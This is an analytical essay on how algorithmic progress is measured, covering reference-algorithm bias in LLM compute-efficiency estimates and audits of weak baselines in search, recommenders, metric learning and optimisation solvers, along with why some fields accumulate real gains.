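*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the choice of reference algorithm and compute scale. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Measuring against the LSTM would then show a further 10x of progress over those seven years, about 39% a year, even though neither algorithm had changed.

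The problem's effect on Ho and colleagues' regression is less certain than the essay implies. Their formula allows better methods to shift the scaling curve each year but not to make it steeper. If a new design has a steeper curve and models grow every year, the regression splits the effect between compute and time, and may attribute too much of it to time. The size of any error depends on the mix of models in the data.

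An estimate for a fixed target does not drift in this way. If algorithms don't improve, the compute needed to reach a loss of 3.0 stays the same, however large other training runs become. The drawback is that the estimated rate of progress depends on the target. Harder targets take more compute, and scale-dependent methods save more at larger scales. This could be one reason Erdil and Besiroglu found much faster progress at harder levels of image recognition.

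Using the first version's figures, Forethought estimated what the reconstruction would have shown if compute had not grown. The total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400x at the frontier but only 155x for training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the halving time for the compute required lengthens from about 7 months to about 13. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer. The later changes and mixture-of-experts designs contribute only about 2.7x over the eight years, which is equivalent to a halving every five or six years.

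Patel and Han's retraining experiments provide a rate measured from a newer reference, GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. When they measured better models and better data together, the saving was 1.57x a year, or about 15x in six years, well below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains. They warn that their runs were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains, so 1.57x may be too low for the frontier.

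The right reference depends on what the estimate is for. Someone assessing a treaty that caps training runs needs the rate of algorithmic progress with compute fixed at the cap. Forethought argues that if most past gains needed growing compute, such a cap would remain effective for longer than a rate of 3x a year suggests.

### How far to trust the LSTM's slope

The reconstruction depends on an extrapolation that Ho calls heroic. The LSTM runs ended below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the 2023 frontier is above 10²², so the fitted line extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Small errors in the slope therefore produce very large errors in the estimated gain. In the hypothetical case above, where the gain rose from 5x to 500x, changing the old method's exponent from 0.06 to 0.063 lowers the final gain to about 210x, and changing it to 0.057 raises the gain to about 1,300x.

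Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total is to the slopes and got a range from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year over eleven years. The annual rate varies much less than the total, and even the low end is substantial progress. But the total's range is too wide to show whether the reconstruction explains all of the 22,000x or only a small part of it.

The Transformer's slope has some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.094, and an earlier study with the same tokenizer and similar text found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. There is little to check the LSTM's slope against, and related experiments gave conflicting results. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs in speech models. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in slope between several translation models, some of which combined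 the two designs.

A weak baseline could also distort the slope of the scaling curve. Suppose, hypothetically, that poor tuning made the LSTM use 1.2 times as much compute as it needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP and twice as much at 10¹⁷, because good settings are harder to find for larger models, while the Transformer wasted none. The growing waste would make the LSTM's curve look flatter than it is. Extrapolating to 10²² FLOP would then overstate the gain about sevenfold, even though the LSTM never used more than twice the compute it needed in the experiments. If the waste were a constant factor of 2, the gain would be overstated only twofold at any scale.

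Kaplan's rule is a precedent for this kind of error, since it too came from slopes measured in small, imperfectly set-up models. Two estimates provide a rough check at a larger scale. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the Transformer's gain over the LSTM to 91x at the 2017 frontier, while Sanderson and colleagues (2025) had estimated 20–50x at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both support a gain well above the 6–8x of the smallest models, but the lower estimate suggests that the extrapolation may be too high. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size at the frontier.

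### Data, post-training and mixture-of-experts designs

The study also leaves out much of what developers have improved. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and the period they studied ends before developers began training models to reason at length. Another Epoch AI analysis estimated that this training was equivalent to about a 10x increase in pretraining compute. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than steeper scaling curves do, though better data might itself make the curves steeper.

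Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Forethought expects the gain to grow, because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds at the task, and small models rarely do.

There is more evidence on mixture-of-experts designs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these give at most a 2x gain at every scale, but Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with compute. If Forethought is right, the reconstruction understates how much progress depends on scale, and the dense Transformer also becomes an outdated reference.

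Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most careful support in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, and first searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each kind of model. At large scales, mixture-of-experts models worked best with much larger batches than dense models, so shared settings would have put one kind at a disadvantage. The gain from mixture-of-experts over dense models followed a power law in compute and was larger when each token used a smaller share of the network. For a design that activates about 3% of its experts, the formula predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP.

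To test the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is strong evidence for a gain above 2x, although training both models on the same text does not compare the most efficient dense run with the most efficient mixture-of-experts run.

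Other estimates vary widely. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports an average gain of about 3x between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, increasing with compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) puts the gain at 20x for 10²⁰ FLOP and above 40x beyond 10²⁵. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of 1.7x, to illustrate its results. The designs differ in the number and size of their experts, so the figures need not agree, but baselines of unequal quality would also produce a spread from 1.7x to 20x at the same compute.

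Theory offers some support for the smaller role. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, if one counts only the parameters active for each token. Adding experts then mainly shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper.

Replacing the assumed 2x with 7x would raise the reconstruction from 3,360x to about 12,000x. That may be too high for the period, since Gundlach and colleagues date the better recipes for scaling the number of experts to after 2023. Annual growth would change less. A gain that doubles from 20x to 40x while compute grows 100,000-fold adds only about 9% a year at the historical pace of scaling, so annual growth measured against a dense Transformer would be low but no longer zero.

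### Measuring against last year's methods

A developer can avoid most of the distortion by using a recent reference algorithm. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies already do this by comparing each new model with their own methods that are no more than a year old. Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the remaining bias.

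In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its researchers extend the scaling curve of the 2025 methods and find that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a compute-efficiency gain of about 3x.

This calculation measures the 2026 methods at three times the compute the company had when it used the 2025 methods. To remove that advantage, the researchers would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

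Before rounding, the first figure is 3.3x, which is a third too high. Correcting it leaves about three quarters of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The bias is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. If a gain grows as the cube root of compute, tripling compute makes the gain 1.4 times as large, while a thousandfold increase makes it ten times as large. In another of Davidson's invented examples, with a longer interval, developers discover mixture-of-experts designs when training runs use 10²² FLOP and measure the gain at 10²⁵. They measure a 4x gain, but would have found 1.1x if they had held compute constant.

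The arithmetic is correct, but the reassuring conclusion depends on how companies calculate their gains, and Davidson is guessing at that. Davidson asks them to publish the data needed for both calculations, partly because an inflated gain also inflates estimates of the returns to research effort. The argument also does not show that estimates spanning a decade, such as the reconstruction from the LSTM, are sound.

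Growing compute may also affect which methods researchers find. Forethought suggests that larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to notice, because their advantage becomes large enough to see even against a well-tuned baseline. A badly implemented Transformer today would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If Forethought is right, holding compute constant would slow the discovery of new methods as well as reduce the gain from each. Davidson's second calculation corrects only for the smaller gains.

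## Testing whether a field has really advanced

A field can publish a long series of improvements, each statistically significant, while its best results barely move. Researchers have checked for this by plotting absolute scores on the same test over the years, rerunning old and new methods under equal conditions, and running old and new software on both old and new computers. The results varied by field, from almost no progress in a decade to a fiftyfold gain in two decades.

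### Plotting scores on an unchanged test

A paper that compares a new method with a baseline reports an absolute score for each. If many papers use the same test, anyone can plot the scores by year and ignore the claimed gains. A weak baseline adds a low point to the plot but doesn't raise the best scores.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) tested whether ad hoc retrieval had really advanced. In this task, a search system ranks the documents in a fixed collection for each new query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation, supplies the collections, the queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. To score a query, researchers go down the ranking and, at each relevant document, calculate the share of results so far that are relevant. They then average these shares. Mean average precision is the average score over all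 queries, and it runs from 0 to 1.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper on the same survey, covers 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Scores on TREC-7, a collection from 1998, show no upward trend. Across all the ad hoc collections, only three papers had results above the best original competition entry. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on TREC-7, higher than all but four of the results published after its release. Later researchers had an advantage over the original entrants because they could study the queries and judgements in advance. The method can detect progress, since scores on a web search task from 2003 did rise.

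TREC changes its queries every year, so a score from 1994 can't be meaningfully compared with one from 2005. To get around this, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from that period. Because these systems stayed the same, their scores showed how hard each collection was, which put the original entries on a common scale. Neither the median nor the top entries had improved overall.

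Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) object in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the original plots mix results from long and short queries. The best competition entries mostly used long queries, which included a description of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only a few words. Among results for short queries, later papers beat the best competition score more than once on every collection, and most of them beat it on two collections. Weak baselines were common, but the claim that search had not improved at all was too strong.

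Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether techniques that improve a weak baseline improve a strong one. They applied six techniques for making search results more varied to 71 existing sets of results. A significant improvement over a weak baseline did not reliably predict an improvement over a strong one, and sometimes the technique made the strong baseline worse. Researchers can therefore correctly measure gains over weak baselines without raising the best scores in the field.

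If there was a plateau, it did not last. Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still compared new models with cherry-picked baselines, and doubted that neural networks had brought real advances. About a year later, after Transformer models such as BERT had arrived, Lin withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). In a 2019 TREC evaluation with plenty of training data, most neural models beat the traditional ones, according to *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020).

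An unchanged test can become unfair to new methods. TREC's assessors judge only documents that earlier systems ranked highly, and the scoring normally counts the rest as irrelevant. A neural model may find relevant documents that nobody judged, so real progress can look like stagnation. To check for this, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) had assessors judge what neural models retrieved from a collection built in 1999.

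In other fields, nobody can draw the plot because the papers share too few tests. One example is pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network so that it is smaller or takes less compute to run. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found 195 different combinations of dataset and network. The most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one.

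Even on the most common combinations of dataset and network, later pruning methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. This is weak evidence of stagnation, because researchers pruned their networks by different amounts and rarely reported how much results varied between runs. Pruning clearly works, since removing the smallest parameters can shrink a network substantially without reducing its accuracy. But Blalock and colleagues could not tell how much pruning had improved over three decades, and a 2015 paper had reintroduced a method from 1989.

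### Rerunning old and new methods

When scores from different papers are not comparable, researchers can rerun the methods themselves. This takes far more work than plotting published scores, but it also corrects weak baselines that every paper in a field has copied.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. Many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested the contrastive loss against 12 other objectives, none of them older, using the same network and automatic tuning for all. They found that performance was nearly flat up to 2019. They traced some of the contrastive loss's poor published results to a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the information in each batch.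 Most later papers had cited those results instead of rerunning the method.

Newer objectives made real gains over the contrastive loss on car and product photographs, though far smaller than the published ones. On car photographs, the nearest match was correct for 85.5% of queries with the best newer objective, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive loss. On product photographs, the figures were 76.2% and 73.1%. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest score, at 68.1%.

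Practice in the field has only partly changed. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) notes that tuning with a fair validation procedure was still not standard. *PD-Loss* (2025), which proposes another objective, did tune all four of its baselines, but one paper cannot represent the field. None of the baselines was the 2006 contrastive loss, so the comparison does not directly measure progress since then.

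The problem is more persistent in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods and could reproduce only seven. Simple, well-tuned methods often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, while the neural method did so for 42%. In a larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

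Weak baselines persisted after these audits. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found untuned baselines in a newer line of work, along with baselines that researchers had weakened by limiting the size of their internal representations. Most of the baselines were themselves recent neural models, so a weakness in one paper can carry over to the next. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined four recommenders from 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion models, a technique best known from image generation. According to the 2026 version by Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema, well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the original papers' reported results. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of reproducibility studies, finds that these studies have better documentation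 but rely on a narrow set of datasets and algorithms.

Fluid simulation is a more extreme case. McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 79% of the papers that claimed a learned solver beat a conventional one. When they reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the conventional solver did better in seven. One learned solver's advantage fell from 1,000x to 7x, and another went from 24x faster than its baseline to 10x slower.

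The selected papers were mostly highly cited and on simple geometries, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Three learned solvers also kept some advantage. The 7x gain that remained from the original 1,000x is large by most standards, although it is only 28% of the original on a logarithmic scale. Papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements. The search for papers ended in April 2023, so the 79% figure describes the field's early years and may not hold for newer work.

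### Swapping old and new software and hardware

Rerunning old and new software on one computer measures progress in methods. To compare this progress with progress in hardware, researchers also need an old computer, which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) found for *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs.

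Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three released between 2016 and 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. These are the average numbers solved:

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 53 (26%) | 80 (40%) |
| 2016–2019 | 94 (47%) | 191 (96%) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. If we take the best solver in each group for each problem, both groups solve 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

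The table also shows that no single split of the credit between software and hardware is correct, because the split depends on which changes first. Compared with the old solvers on the old computer, new software alone solves 41 more problems, new hardware alone solves 27 more, and the two together solve 138 more. If the software changes first, it gets credit for 41 of the 138, or 30%. If the hardware changes first, it gets credit for 27, which leaves 111, or 80%, for the software. The combined gain may exceed the sum of the separate gains because the new solvers relied on features that the old computer lacked. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 contest, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest in its group on the old one.

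The old group may also be a weak baseline because it may not have included the best solvers of its time. BerkMin, a successful solver from around 2001, would not run on a modern operating system, and other old source code had disappeared. Researchers had also used this set of problems to tune later solvers. Both faults favour the new software. A count of solved problems is also not a compute-equivalent gain, since it does not show how much extra computation an old solver would have needed.

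In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) directly measured speedups in linear programming, which finds the best values for variables under linear constraints, and mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines solve such problems to plan crews, and power companies solve them to plan power stations. The researchers first ran the same old code on old and new computers and found that the new hardware was about 20 times faster. They then ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old result for each problem with the fastest new one.

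| Problem type | Speedup from algorithms | Per year | Speedup including hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9x | 12% | 180x |
| Mixed-integer | 50x | 22% | 1,000x |

The mixed-integer figure covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours. One benchmark of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these. A speedup calculated only from problems that both generations could solve leaves out most of this improvement.

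If failures are included, the speedup depends on how much time researchers choose to count for a problem that a solver never finished. With a one-hour limit, and failures counted as one hour, the speedup on that benchmark is 37x. With a 24-hour limit, it is 335x. If each failure counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, it is 8,125x. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50x speedup and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

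Some bias in favour of the new solvers remains. All the solvers ran with default settings, and the old ones would probably gain more from tuning by hand. Companies had also tuned their newer solvers on these benchmark problems. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old mixed-integer solvers used one, so part of the 50x speedup may come from running operations in parallel rather than from needing fewer of them. One of the researchers worked for FICO, which sells one of the solvers. Hernandez and Brown raise a similar concern about an earlier 21-year record of progress in linear programming, which came from the head of the solver company Gurobi. But these biases could not plausibly explain why the new solvers can solve problems in minutes that the old ones could not solve in a day.

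Progress has continued since then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup from software and hardware since the early 2000s at 1,000x to 1,000,000x, and attributes it to many small improvements rather than any one technique. None of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020, but developers now use GPUs increasingly well for linear programs. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several Chinese companies have entered the market since 2019 and that some of their solvers already rank near the top of independent benchmarks.

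### What an audit that finds no gain leaves open

Simple methods matched neural recommenders published over several years, whereas newer mathematical solvers can solve problems that older ones could not. The audits in metric learning and search fall between these extremes, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence that a whole field made no progress.

Musgrave and colleagues compared training objectives while holding the network fixed, so their comparison could not detect progress in networks, which was considerable. Before any metric learning, a network called GoogLeNet found the right nearest match for 41% of the bird photographs, and a later version with batch normalization found it for 51%. Musgrave and colleagues credit image networks with dramatic improvements in nearly every area of computer vision. Some papers had compared a new objective on a better network with an old objective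 on a worse one, so the gain was real but came from the network.

In search, ten years of changes to one family of methods produced few gains over the best early systems, and then switching to Transformers produced a large one. Blalock and colleagues likewise found that switching to a better network usually helped more than pruning the existing one. In language modeling, most of the changes to the Transformer that Narang and colleagues tested did little, although the Transformer itself was a major advance over the LSTM. An audit of Transformer variants from 2018 to 2021 would have missed that advance.

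Switching to a new family of methods doesn't guarantee progress either. Neural recommenders were a new family, but simple methods still beat most of the ones the auditors could reproduce. An audit therefore has to include the best methods from older families as well as the latest variants.

Scores can also stay flat while the computation needed to reach them falls. The survey of search papers recorded the quality of the results but not the computation used to produce them, and only 8 of the 108 papers were mainly about efficiency. If researchers had found ways to get the same rankings with a tenth of the computation, the plot would look the same, even though this would be a 10x gain in algorithmic efficiency by the definition used for AI training.

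Scores may stop rising because the test has a ceiling. In search, human assessors disagree about which documents are relevant, which limits the score even a perfect system could reach. Kharazmi and colleagues cite a small study that gives this explanation some support, but they also cite an experiment that nearly doubled a system's score by choosing ideal query terms, which suggests that there was still room for better systems.

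### Carrying a rate from one field to another

Rates of algorithmic progress differ too much between fields for forecasters to borrow one from a field with good data when nobody has measured the rate in the field they are forecasting. At the pace of the last two decades, better algorithms would cut the time needed to solve a mixed-integer problem by a factor of about 7 in ten years. At the 2.83x a year estimated for language models, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 33,000 over the same period. The two figures measure different quantities, but even allowing for that, there is no reason to expect one field to progress at the same rate as the other. Ho and colleagues note that some areas of computing have stagnated while others improved rapidly.

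The number of papers reporting improvements cannot show whether a field has advanced. Search, recommendation and fluid simulation all had plenty of papers reporting significant improvements. Before applying a rate of progress to any of these fields, a forecaster would need to see scores rise on an unchanged test, or see newer methods beat well-tuned older ones when someone reruns both.

Such evidence exists for language models. Level-based estimates use the first approach by tracking losses or scores on shared tests. Patel and Han used the second when they retrained yearly recipes. They also combined recipes and datasets from different years, which resembles the swaps between old and new solvers and computers. Newer recipes and data needed less compute in those experiments, so false gains cannot account for all the progress in language models. A field without such evidence may have advanced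 just as quickly, but a forecast for it should include the possibility of no progress.

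## Why some fields accumulate real gains and others do not

Audits show which fields advanced, but not why. Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* (2020) excerpts a report by Matthew Hutson for *Science* that gathered several of the discouraging audits. Hutson described "phantom progress" in recommender systems and reported that a dozen training objectives for image retrieval had brought no gain in accuracy since 2006, though Musgrave and colleagues measured small gains on two of their three datasets. But Hutson wrote about stalled fields, and a list of those cannot show why they stalled, because thriving fields may have the same research practices.

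In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) complains that researchers would rather devise statistical tests than find out why open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing work so well in machine learning. The useful evidence comes from only a few comparisons, either of the same methods judged in two ways or of several fields on one scale.

### Who runs the comparison

Researchers look for a bug when their own method gives a bad result, but they tend to accept a bad result from an older method. They can also choose the datasets on which their own method does best. A neutral organiser has no reason to favour one method in either of these ways.

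*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compared how often newer methods beat older ones in the papers that introduced them and in later papers by people who had invented neither method. The methods clean the raw data from a chip that detects chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the introducing papers, but only 64% of the 77 comparisons in the later papers.

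Both figures cover the same pairs of methods, so a general improvement in methods over time can't explain the gap. The neutral figure of 64% is still above 50%, so newer methods were better on average. Buchka and colleagues counted wins without measuring their size, did not search the literature systematically, and knew which papers were neutral when they judged the results. The 64% may also be too low, because neutral testers can misuse a new method they don't know well. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* therefore advises testers to become equally familiar with every method or to involve the inventors.

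This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes. It shows that the choice of judge affects which gains are published, but not that a field with neutral judges advances faster. Neutral judging can prevent false gains from being counted, but real gains still require good ideas. The TREC search competitions had neutral organisers and new queries every year, yet Armstrong and colleagues found no overall improvement among the entries between 1994 and 2005.

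Hidden tests may matter less than neutral referees. Researchers who try many methods on a public test may end up with one that suits only that test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of this in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where a public ranking guided the entrants and a separate test, used once, decided the winner.

The rankings of ImageNet models also held up on new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing networks on newly collected photographs. On one version of the new test, the 13 best networks each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of top-five accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes a harder test of the rankings using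 ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. When researchers retrained the main networks of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the networks ranked in the same order. Hardt concludes that rankings carry over between datasets but scores do not.

Hardt doubts that this will hold for language models, because some have been trained on more test-like material than others. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also describes public leaderboards with fixed tasks as prone to this kind of contamination. Hidden tests probably matter more for language models than they did for image classifiers.

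### Whether an old method can take the record

Recommendation research suggests that shared data is not enough to produce real gains. Researchers had public datasets and agreed measures of error, yet simple methods still matched most of the neural ones. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* offers an explanation by comparing two recommendation tests.

The first is the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict how viewers would rate films. Netflix kept the test ratings secret, used half of them for a public leaderboard, and decided the winner on the other half. The second is MovieLens 10M, a public collection of ratings. Researchers tested new methods on it and ran the baselines themselves. Both tests measure the typical error of a predicted rating, so lower is better.

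The baseline in both was matrix factorization, which describes each viewer and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. An early version had an error of about 0.923 (adjusted to the leaderboard's easier test set), and later teams in the Netflix contest reduced the error of the same basic method to 0.8985. That improvement is about two and a half times the leading entry's gain between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes.

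On MovieLens, researchers reported errors of 0.80 to 0.83 for several versions of matrix factorization. Five years of new methods lowered the best published error from 0.7815 to 0.7634. Researchers at Google then reran matrix factorization carefully. It reached 0.7720 with ordinary training and 0.7633 with a Bayesian version that had ranked among the worst in earlier papers. Adding techniques that Netflix contestants had developed about ten years earlier lowered the error to 0.7485.

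Published results on MovieLens improved fairly steadily, so requiring every paper to beat the best published result would not have prevented the false gains. Even the best result was weak, because nobody had published one from a well-tuned old method. A Netflix contestant could climb the leaderboard by tuning an old method, whereas a researcher who did the same on MovieLens would have had trouble publishing the result. The NanoGPT speedrun is like the Netflix Prize in that an entrant can take the record just by finding better settings.

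This comparison is unusually informative because both tests come from the same field. But the tests also differed in prize money, secrecy and who ran the baselines, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. And it concerns the quality of the evidence more than the pace of invention.

### Small gains and noisy tests

A field can also fail to accumulate gains when everyone is honest and competent. Suppose repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a laboratory runs 20 variants once each, none of which has any effect. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will appear about 0.56 points better than the original.

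| Worthless variants tried | Average lead of the best, one run each | Average lead of the best, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.35 points | 0.16 points |
| 20 | 0.56 points | 0.25 points |
| 100 | 0.75 points | 0.34 points |

Suppose a laboratory runs a new method 20 times and reports its best score, but runs an equally good original method only once. The new method will usually appear to lead. If the laboratory also ran the original method 20 times and kept its best score, the lead would average zero. A baseline that gets one run against 20 is therefore weak even if its settings are perfect.

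If one of the 20 variants really is better by 0.2 points, it will finish first only about 15% of the time with one run each. Five runs of each variant raise the chance to about 38%. With single runs, the laboratory will usually publish one of the other 19, and the next laboratory will build on a change that does nothing. If the true gain were 2 points, the right variant would nearly always finish first with a single run. Large gains therefore accumulate even when laboratories run each variant only once, while small gains can get lost even with five runs.

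*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) explains that true improvements shrink as scores on a mature test approach the ceiling, so the same amount of noise has more influence on the results. For example, a method that removes a tenth of the errors adds 4 points to a score of 60% but only 0.2 points to a score of 98%.

Pretraining loss is much more precise than most benchmark scores because it averages over a very large number of tokens. When Narang and colleagues added SwiGLU to a Transformer, the loss fell by 11 times the standard deviation between baseline runs. Developers who track loss can therefore recognise improvements they would miss with benchmark scores, which may be one reason language models kept advancing.

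The arithmetic is certain, but the evidence that noise explains the differences between fields is weaker. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards. Oh counted a pair of models as fragile unless the one with the better average also won more than 60% of the tasks, led by a margin that was not tiny relative to the variation between tasks, and kept its lead when up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. The share of fragile pairs was 39% and 44% on two language-model leaderboards, about 60% on three for tabular data, and 62% and 75% on two for time-series forecasting.

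That order fits what retests have found. In one experiment on long-range forecasting, one-layer linear models beat the Transformers they were tested against on all nine datasets. However, Oh measured variation between tasks, not between repeated runs, and looked at the leaderboards at one moment rather than over time. The choice of measure also matters, because the two forecasting leaderboards cover the same models and data and differ only in whether they average absolute or squared errors. Oh does not claim to explain why some leaderboards are more fragile than others.

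### The cost of rerunning a rival's method

If a rival's method takes months to rebuild, most researchers will copy its published score or run a rough version. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho makes the effort of rerunning other people's work central to a theory of progress. He attributes machine learning's rapid progress to shared data, shared code that others can run almost instantly, and public challenges with a leaderboard. Researchers need the data for a common test, the code to build on the winning entry, and the challenge for a common goal. According to Donoho, fields with all three progress much faster.

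Donoho supports this with case histories and almost 50 years of personal experience. One case is a series of Pentagon-funded contests in which entrants could keep their methods secret, so everyone learned who had won but not necessarily how. Donoho adds that a set of random tweaks can win a close contest by luck, and that only a community that can inspect the code will find this out. These are good reasons to expect the three practices to affect progress, but Donoho doesn't measure the rate of progress in fields with and without them.

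The recommender cases fit the theory badly. Donoho classes the Netflix Prize as a contest without widespread code sharing, yet contestants produced well-tuned results, perhaps because they described their methods in workshop papers and online. MovieLens had public data, a simple documented procedure and plenty of code, but researchers reported false gains on it for five years. Making experiments easy to rerun evidently doesn't help much if nobody benefits from rerunning them well.

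AI systems are now making reruns much easier. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that introduced deep learning methods in leading scientific journals. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to build a reasonable baseline for each task, using one script that ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors. The median baseline scored 0.955 on a scale where 0 matches a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average, and 1 matches the published method. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the baseline equalled or beat the published method.

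Some of the baselines were neural networks, and the task descriptions given to the model usually included the published method's score. On six tasks the baseline recovered less than half of the published method's advantage, so the published gains were not all false. Ellington and colleagues draw no conclusion about which fields have the weakest baselines, because each of the eight scientific fields had only three to six tasks. If false gains stay common in fields where a strong baseline now takes half an hour of computing, computing time was not the main obstacle to running one.

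### What a failed method costs its users

In principle, users who lose money or time to methods that don't work will abandon them, and developers will stop building on them. Airlines that use a solver to schedule their crews, for example, notice if a new version is slower. The large gains in mathematical solvers fit this explanation. So does a remark in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that people who run real systems often have more reason to improve an established method than to invent a new one.

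Search engines and online shops lose money when their rankings are poor, yet academic search still had a decade of weak results and recommendation research had years of false gains. This is probably because the users of most of the published methods were other researchers, who needed something to compare with and lost nothing if it was bad. Whether a field accumulates real gains depends on whether the people who use its published methods lose something when those methods perform poorly.

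Even those users may choose for other reasons. Donoho describes how Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, quickly became almost compulsory. He had studied several competing packages and thought Seurat spread because it was easy to adopt and drew attractive plots, almost regardless of anything else. High stakes can also slow testing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that practical and ethical constraints prevent medical researchers from improving treatments by rapid trial against a benchmark, the way AI researchers improve models. All the evidence for and against this cause is anecdotal.

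### Larger compute and the case of private laboratories

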